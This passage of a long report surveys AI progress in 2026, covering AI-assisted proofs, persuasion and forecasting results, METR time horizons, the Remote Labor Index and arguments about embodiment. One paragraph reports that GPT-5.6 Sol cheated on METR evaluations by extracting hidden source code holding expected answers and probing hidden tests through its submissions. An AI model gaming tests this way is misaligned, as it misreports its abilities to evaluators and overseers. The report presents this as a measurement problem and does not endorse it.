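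Earlier human work also gave the agents a strong start. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had built breakdowns out of an infinite series of layers, each well behaved on its own. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth, so it didn't meet Clay's conditions. Quanta Magazine says the AI-assisted work relied heavily on theirs, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, calls the pair the heroes of the story.

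Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models on closely related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that news of their work led OpenAI to focus on the version with an outside force. OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

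The Lean check gives good reason to think the theorem is true, but human review has been slower. AFP reported in November that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had not fully vetted it (*Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Gulf News). OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

The October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and their checking is much patchier. Xena reports that under half came with any Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Of the 290 results with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but by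 mid-November nobody had systematically run them on many of the papers.

So "722 proofs" is a count of claims, and how much confidence each one deserves depends on how well someone has checked it. The count also can't give a success rate without the number of problems the model tried and failed to solve. Even so, specialists were impressed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", although they worry that rushing to translate everything into Lean could do lasting damage to mathematics.

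### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most important claim came on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open question in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line.

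The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. The hypothesis limits how far off such estimates can be, even for numbers too large for any computer to check.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. This removes most of the worry that the proved theorem is subtly easier than the real hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers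 come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function for which mathematicians have made a similar conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published records of the checks on the broader version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

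People trust the proof much more than they understand it. Alpöge says that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he hasn't yet mastered all the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a guide to the methods, but Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that a complete human explanation was still missing. Clay's website listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing was bound to lag behind the Lean check.

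Alpöge had been planning an attack on the problem since he was a student. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives his account, in which he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then found the crucial step. That step was a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, which replaces something that an older argument about a simpler setting takes for granted. The work took about six weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

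Alpöge works for Anthropic and made the announcement the day after the company's shares began trading. That is a reason to be more cautious about the division of credit, which nobody outside the company has verified. It doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, because anyone with a large enough computer can check it.

Experts also differ on what the collaboration means. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. Nestor Guillen of New York University thought the exchange between Alpöge and Claude made AI look "more like a tool". Both could be right, because Claude may have found a step that no living mathematician would have found, but may also have needed a mathematician to guide it.

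The Erdős test gives the clearest evidence of what software can do alone, because nobody guided the models during their attempts. The two famous results are far more impressive as mathematics, but people chose the target and guided the work in both.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Solving a mathematical problem involves no opponent, so none of these results shows that software can outwit a person. Persuasion is a closer test. In June 2026 researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Their paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), reports that the AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

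The donations are the more convincing result, because giving away money is a bigger commitment than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind. The comparison with professionals also matters, since beating untrained volunteers would be little evidence that the software can beat experts. But we can't judge the size of the effect from a ratio alone, because three times a small sum may still be small.

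A person can be persuaded without being outwitted. Someone who hears accurate facts about a charity and decides to donate has not lost anything. The AI would have outwitted her if it had misled her or talked her into something she was determined to refuse. The study does show that software can beat human experts at winning over a third party, which is how lawyers, salespeople and politicians compete.

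Software competes against people in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events (including the arrival of AGI), runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup, which an AI system has won for the first time. Competitors estimate the probability of each event. Someone who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores higher than someone who gave it 60 per cent if it happens, and lower if it doesn't.

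The questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data. This is an advantage over most benchmarks. But one season is a small sample. A forecaster who makes slightly bolder predictions than everyone else can finish first through luck, and the more AI systems enter, the more likely one of them is to do so. Several high finishes by the same system would be better evidence than one win.

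### When answers are slow or costly to check

There is a strong case that mathematics is special, because developers can train a model on answers that a computer checks. The ARC Prize team thought reasoning models depended on this kind of feedback. Developers can't supply it for a 20-year plan for a school system, for example, because they would have to wait 20 years for each reward and would then struggle to tell what had caused the result.

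Checking also helps after training, because it turns an unreliable system into a reliable one. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 92 per cent. In mathematics, Lean can identify a correct proof, and the failed attempts cost only money. In a field without such a check, a user would have 50 confidently worded answers and no way to tell which to trust, and picking one at random would give a correct answer only 5 per cent of the time.

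This advantage has limits even in mathematics. Epoch made 172 attempts at the Erdős problems that Astra never solved, and all failed. Copies of the same model are not independent, and if none can find the necessary idea, running more won't help.

The opposing view is that mathematics is where AI's general progress shows up first. The Navier–Stokes proof provides the best argument for this. OpenAI's agents reached their argument before Astra translated it into Lean, so they couldn't have used a finished Lean check to confirm that they had succeeded. They had to judge a long, informal argument for themselves, much as a historian or an economist does. If models learned to do that by practising on problems with checkable answers, some of the skill may transfer to subjects without checkable answers.

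Many other fields share some of mathematics' advantage of having checkable results. Programmers can run tests on code, forecasters eventually learn what happened, and developers can quickly measure persuasion by counting donations. AI research is partly checkable, since an experiment produces a score, though perhaps only after days of computing.

Human experts need feedback too. A chess player learns quickly from her losses, while a diplomat may never find out whether a different approach would have prevented a war. Where feedback is poor, software will learn more slowly, but the human experts it has to beat may not be very good either. So software could surpass people at this kind of judgement fairly early, though we would find it hard to prove.

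I think people who hold the special-case view are right about the pace of progress but too confident about where it will stop. Fast, exact checking probably explains much of why AI went from 5 per cent on Tier 4 to research of this quality in little more than a year, and we shouldn't expect the same speed in law or public policy. But the forecasting win and the persuasion study make it hard to argue that software can beat experts only where a computer can verify the answer.

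The persuasion result also makes the remaining fields harder to judge, because AI is already more persuasive than debate champions. Lean will reject a wrong proof however well the author argues, but people may have little to go on when judging a policy recommendation except how convincing it sounds.

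## Work done entirely at a computer: METR's task lengths and the Remote Labor Index

Most computer work consists of ordinary jobs, such as fixing a program, editing a video or drawing a floor plan. Two groups have measured how much of this work AI software can do, and their results seem to contradict each other. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects with a median length of about 11.5 hours, and the same model did acceptable work on one project in 24.

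### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than the time the model spends, which is typically several times shorter.

METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, the shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours. Each task has full instructions and a clear goal, and a program can score the result.

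METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Some tasks have no reliable human time, so METR uses estimates for them.

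Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

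Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same curve, at the shorter task length where the chance of success is 80 per cent.

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a very shallow curve, with a k of about 0.6. On a task four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, the model would still succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The shallow slope also makes small improvements in success rate look large when measured by the horizon. If the model's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from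 50 to 60 per cent and the slope stayed the same, its 50 per cent horizon would double.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent rate also doesn't show that the model is less reliable than the people METR hired, because METR leaves their failed attempts out when it averages their times.

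### From four minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50 per cent horizon has grown. The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 are the rounded figures in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
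| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The Astra figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on November 20. METR had added much longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from the news outlet The Information, which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

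The estimated doubling time depends on where the series starts. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A common estimate, four months, falls between the two.

These rates give a rough date for software that can do a month of work. A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours:

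doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach one month in about 11 months, in January 2027. Doubling every four months would take 15 months, until May 2027, and doubling every 196 days would take about 25 months, until early 2028. METR's original paper used the same kind of projection to put the month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

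The newer Astra figure fits the middle estimate well. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon seven months after Opus 4.6 would be 40 hours, a working week. Reaching 167 hours would take roughly two more doublings, until spring 2027.

Even if this happens, it would show only that software succeeds half the time on month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people had wrongly taken the trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years.

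### Why the date is fragile

METR can locate a model's 50 per cent point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged people to take literally the warning that the figure was "extremely noisy". At four months per doubling, it would take 20 months to get from a 5-hour horizon to a working month, but only five months from a 66-hour horizon. The uncertainty about this one model changes the projected date as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest doubling times. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

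Cheating was an even bigger problem in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Sol's horizon was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

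Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 per cent standard. He argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50 per cent success doesn't address it. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only 4 hours at 80 per cent. He is right that few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. But the 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50 per cent one, and if that continues, it would reach 16 hours after two doublings, or about eight months. A 50 per cent success rate is also much more useful when a computer can check the work, as Lean does for proofs.

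The human times may also be wrong. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors had much less background for each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. METR compares the contractors to new hires or freelancers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticises the sample of people as "exceedingly small" and biased towards the researchers' own peers.

If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the effect on forecast dates is smaller than it seems. Dividing all the horizons by ten would delay the month-long task by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months. But the gap between test tasks and real work may also grow as models improve, which would be a harder problem. The doubling time measured on test tasks would then be too short for real work, and every date based on it would be too early.

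### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real jobs from many fields. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, released it in October 2025.

The index has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the professionals' total working time at over 6,000 hours. The average of over 25 hours per project is about twice the median of 11.5 hours that Scale AI reports, so a minority of the projects must be very long. The median price per project was $200.

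Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work of a paid professional. The AI agent gets the brief and files and must complete the whole project. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The clients don't take part. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit.

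When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5. Those scores represent six, five and four successes out of 240 projects, so the ranking meant very little.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17 per cent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives Fable 5 16.1 per cent. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

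The best score rose about sixfold in less than a year, but some of the increase may come from a better setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a tool for clicking and typing, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate what they produce. The center gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project and the other two models $50 each, explaining that Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have reached its spending limit on many projects.

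Three of the projects show how the agents fall short. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client supplied a recorded voiceover and asked for a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. A third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom was attractive, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was malformed. The evaluators wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's work on any of the three.

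### How both results can be true

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They come with complete written instructions, whereas Lee points out that in a real workplace it may not be clear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. Witkin lists other differences that METR's researchers acknowledge. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set.

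The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are messier than METR's tasks but tidier than many jobs. The freelancer gets a brief and some files and works alone. Neither test includes much messier work, such as persuading three departments to agree on a budget.

The two benchmarks also grade work differently. A program might pass every automatic test and still be so disorganised that no colleague could maintain it. METR reports that scores drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A ring design has no automatic test, so a person has to judge it.

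The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until the judge's pass rate matched the human rate of about 3 per cent. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 per cent. The judge ranked the models well but passed far too many of the newer ones' projects. The center thinks this is because judging requires the skills the agents lack, such as opening a 3D file in the right program and inspecting it. A judge that can't do this reliably won't notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture didn't come from its 3D model.

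The biggest difference is probably the type of work. METR tests mostly programming, which models have practiced extensively with automatic feedback. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, though not to handle physical objects. This difference fits GPT-5's results on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, where it was much stronger in mathematics than in visual processing.

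Task length also doesn't predict difficulty across such varied work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took a professional, the models did no worse on the longer ones. They still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some programming jobs that take people hours. So Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon doesn't imply that it would succeed on half of all 12-hour freelance projects. METR makes no such claim, and expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside programming, in areas including self-driving and computer use, and found exponential growth there too, but at different levels and with less reliable data.

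### Is the difference only about pictures and sound?

A newer test suggests that the visual nature of much freelance work isn't the only reason agents fail at it. If it were, their low scores would be weaker evidence about their reasoning. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers 11 fields including law, finance, biology and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, which is mostly text.

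Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so those scores understate what the models can do. Astra ranks first if the three fields the filters affected are left out. The tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies, and such firms benefit when a test shows that models still have a lot to learn. A zero for every model also doesn't show how close any of them came. Still, finance and law were the hardest fields, and they have little to do with drawing or sound. In the finance tasks, agents had to find what they needed among thousands of files.

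METR's November update, which included more open-ended tasks, supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already begun to use such tasks in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, one of them on conceptual arguments. Designing a test and weighing an argument both need only text, so a lack of eyes or hands can't explain these failures.

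AI companies' records of their own work, which is mostly programming, give another comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two hours, far shorter than the working week that METR's tasks gave for Astra. Success also varied widely with the type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

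In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how each group measures human time. Naam notes that an expert in a particular area may work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR hired. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to about three- or fourfold.

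Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This criticism is more serious because it challenges the doubling time. But OpenAI's figures also show substantial progress: in March its agents succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. Staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Anthropic, because the company redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

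### Which measure comes closer

The Remote Labor Index is the more direct test of whether software can match people at cognitive tasks, because it covers many kinds of work, compares the AI's result with a professional's and requires the whole job to be good enough. By that standard, software was still well behind people in July 2026, although it was catching up quickly. METR's time horizon is better evidence of how fast software is improving at well-defined technical work, and it goes back far enough to show a trend. We can't use it to predict when software will match people at everything they do on a computer, because nobody knows how far progress in programming carries over to other work.

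The index is also limited because it sets the standard at one competent freelancer. A score of 100 per cent would show that software can do these jobs as well as the people who were paid for them, but not that it had surpassed the best designers or architects. A low score doesn't rule out superhuman ability in a single field, since an AI that can't design a ring a jeweller would accept could still prove a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove.

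## Does intelligence need a body? LeCun's argument and a test on word meanings

On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents often failed at jobs that depend on how things look, sound or move. Some researchers see such failures as a sign that a system can't properly understand the world without having lived in it. If they are right, software may not surpass people until engineers build much better robots.

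### What a body might contribute

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean several things. The strongest version is that nothing can think unless it has a body, or has at least had senses. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence rests on know-how, which people get from living in a body and can't write down as rules.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would go from one unknown word to the next without learning what any of them meant. Harnad thought a system could escape this circle only if its senses connected some of its symbols to things in the world. He also proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a machine must hold a conversation and also handle objects as well as a person does, a physical skill that Turing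 had deliberately left out of his test. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article, holds that ChatGPT completely lacks this connection between symbols and the world, and that regularities in language at a very large scale may explain some of its apparent understanding.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument about engineering in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990). He wanted AI researchers to start with machines that move around and react to the real world, instead of with abstract symbols. He pointed out that elephants are intelligent even though they don't play chess. Their intelligence is worth studying, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess without first acquiring an elephant's skills.

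Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is the best-known defender of a narrower claim, that a system needs sensory data to understand the physical world. Such a system wouldn't necessarily need a body, because it could learn from recorded video. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that even in psychology, the theory that concepts get their meaning from the senses doesn't assume that the body is the only possible source.

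Others emphasize action. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error, argues that an intelligent agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions, whereas language models learn from what people have said about the world. An agent can learn this way through a body, but also in a simulation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and the ARC-AGI-3 games require a player to discover the rules by trying things.

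Of these claims, only the sweeping one would make robots necessary for software to outsmart people. Developers can collect video for a system that needs it and build simulations for one that needs practice, although good simulations may be hard to make.

### Could something think without ever having had senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the sweeping claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. Critics of AI use this thesis to argue that language models do not genuinely think because they have no senses.

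One possible exception would refute the thesis. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", which has never been able to sense anything and can't form mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two, and later prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a thinker seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what is conceivable is possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle.

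Chalmers then looks for obstacles, starting with the view of some psychologists and philosophers that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reports that the evidence on how people think about abstract subjects such as mathematics strongly favours non-sensory concepts. He responds in the same way to theories that tie thought to the body or to movement, saying that some thinking probably depends on them but that this doesn't show all thinking must.

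Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and that it might understand space only as mathematics. If it could also read and write, it could learn much more. After reading enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, just as we can think about a historical figure we have never met.

This argument has limits too. Philosophers disagree about how far imagining something shows that it is possible. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that lacking senses doesn't prove they can't.

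Whether software will outsmart people depends more on what it can do than on whether we call it thinking. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on exams such as those for law school, and the two versions usually scored about the same. The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence. Someone can still deny that Claude understood the Riemann Hypothesis, but they would then have to accept that software can solve problems it doesn't understand, including ones that defeated human experts.

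Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence", describes a practical version of a mind with few physical abilities. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) calls it the "Helen-Hawking model of AGI", after Helen Keller and the physicist Stephen Hawking. It would match people's cognition but not their dexterity or the sharpness of their senses, and could interact with the world through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

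The name has the same weakness as Turing's example of Keller, because both Keller and Hawking had learned about the world through a body. Hawking lost most of his movement only as an adult.

Voss also doubts language models. He and Jovanović consider it extremely unlikely that minor improvements will turn them into AGI, mainly because the models don't keep learning after training and, in the pair's view, don't reason robustly. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories fits well with the first complaint. Voss has an interest in doubting language models, because he works for a company that develops a rival approach. But his position shows that someone can doubt today's methods without blaming the lack of a body.

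### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and was chief scientist of Meta's AI research lab. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says language models need a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what happens next. A system with a good world model could plan by trying out actions in the model before carrying any out.

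LeCun argues that the usual way of training language models doesn't suit this job. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If someone walks under a tree, the next frame depends on the movement of thousands of leaves, which no system could predict exactly. A model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains.

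LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, E, turns each scene into a shorter description that leaves out unpredictable details such as the leaves. A predictor, P, then uses that description to predict the description of the next scene. A simple version of the training error, with an action included, would be:

error = ‖P(E(scene now), action) − E(next scene)‖²

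Training adjusts E and P together to make the error small. But the encoder can reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same description, which makes the prediction always right. The system would then have learned nothing, a failure LeCun calls collapse.

LeCun compares a good description to a scientific theory such as the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule. This account of understanding is attractive, but language models also form abstract descriptions internally, though they are trained to predict the next word. The disagreement is about whether those descriptions are good enough for the physical world.

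LeCun also gives an example of learning by acting. Eight-month-old babies in highchairs throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and by ten months they have learned that unsupported objects drop. The babies use their bodies to do this, but a program could drop simulated toys any number of times without a body.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's most striking argument for video is a piece of arithmetic. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

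57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model learns from about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words. At two bytes each, the tokens come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in over 50 times as much data. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish the model's text.

The Next Web reports a different version, in which all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and the child has seen roughly the same amount, so the child's lead of more than fifty to one disappears. With the same waking hours, that implies just under one byte per fibre per second, about a tenth of the rate in Le's version. Other estimates of the data rate are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second for the optic nerves, which would mean the child had seen between 7 and 72 per cent as much data as the internet's text contains.

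Even if we knew the number of bytes, we wouldn't know how much the child had learned. A 300-page novel contains about 600,000 bytes. By the lower of LeCun's two counts, a child takes in that much in a third of a second, even when looking at a blank wall. Most of what the eye sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment before, whereas the novel might describe three generations of a family.

According to Le, LeCun replies that a system needs this redundancy to learn. This is partly right, because a system that learns by predicting missing pieces of its data could learn nothing from random noise, where no part helps predict any other. But the tenth hour of looking at a wall still teaches much less than the first. If repetition is useful only up to a point, bytes are a poor measure of how much two learners have had to learn from.

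People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they have received almost none of the visual data in LeCun's sum yet reason as well as anyone else. They can also learn a good deal about sight from language. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no vision understood colour words much as sighted people do. A comment on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people and count the images that companies use to train their models.

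Blind children show that a mind can develop without a huge volume of visual data. They still touch things, move around and hear, so they don't show that a mind can develop without a body.

LeCun's comparison rightly draws attention to how little language a child needs. A child in a home with little conversation may hear only about 6 million words by the age of five, while the 10¹³ tokens in his comparison are roughly 7.5 trillion words, over a million times as many. Seeing and doing probably explain some of this difference, and a brain that evolution has shaped for learning probably explains some of the rest. But inefficient learning doesn't stop software from surpassing people as long as developers can get enough data. It is a more serious problem in subjects with little text.

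### How models and people rate the same words

Nobody can raise a child on text alone, but a text-only language model has learned in roughly that way. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) therefore think such models can help psychologists distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. This was the idea behind the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

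The researchers used about 4,442 words that appear in two large collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The ratings cover 18 features of each word. Seven of these, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, have no direct link to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, for example how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five concern actions with different parts of the body, including the legs, hands and torso.

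The team gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text only, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers had to change one question to ask how much "human beings" experience something rather than how much "you" do. Each model rated the words four times.

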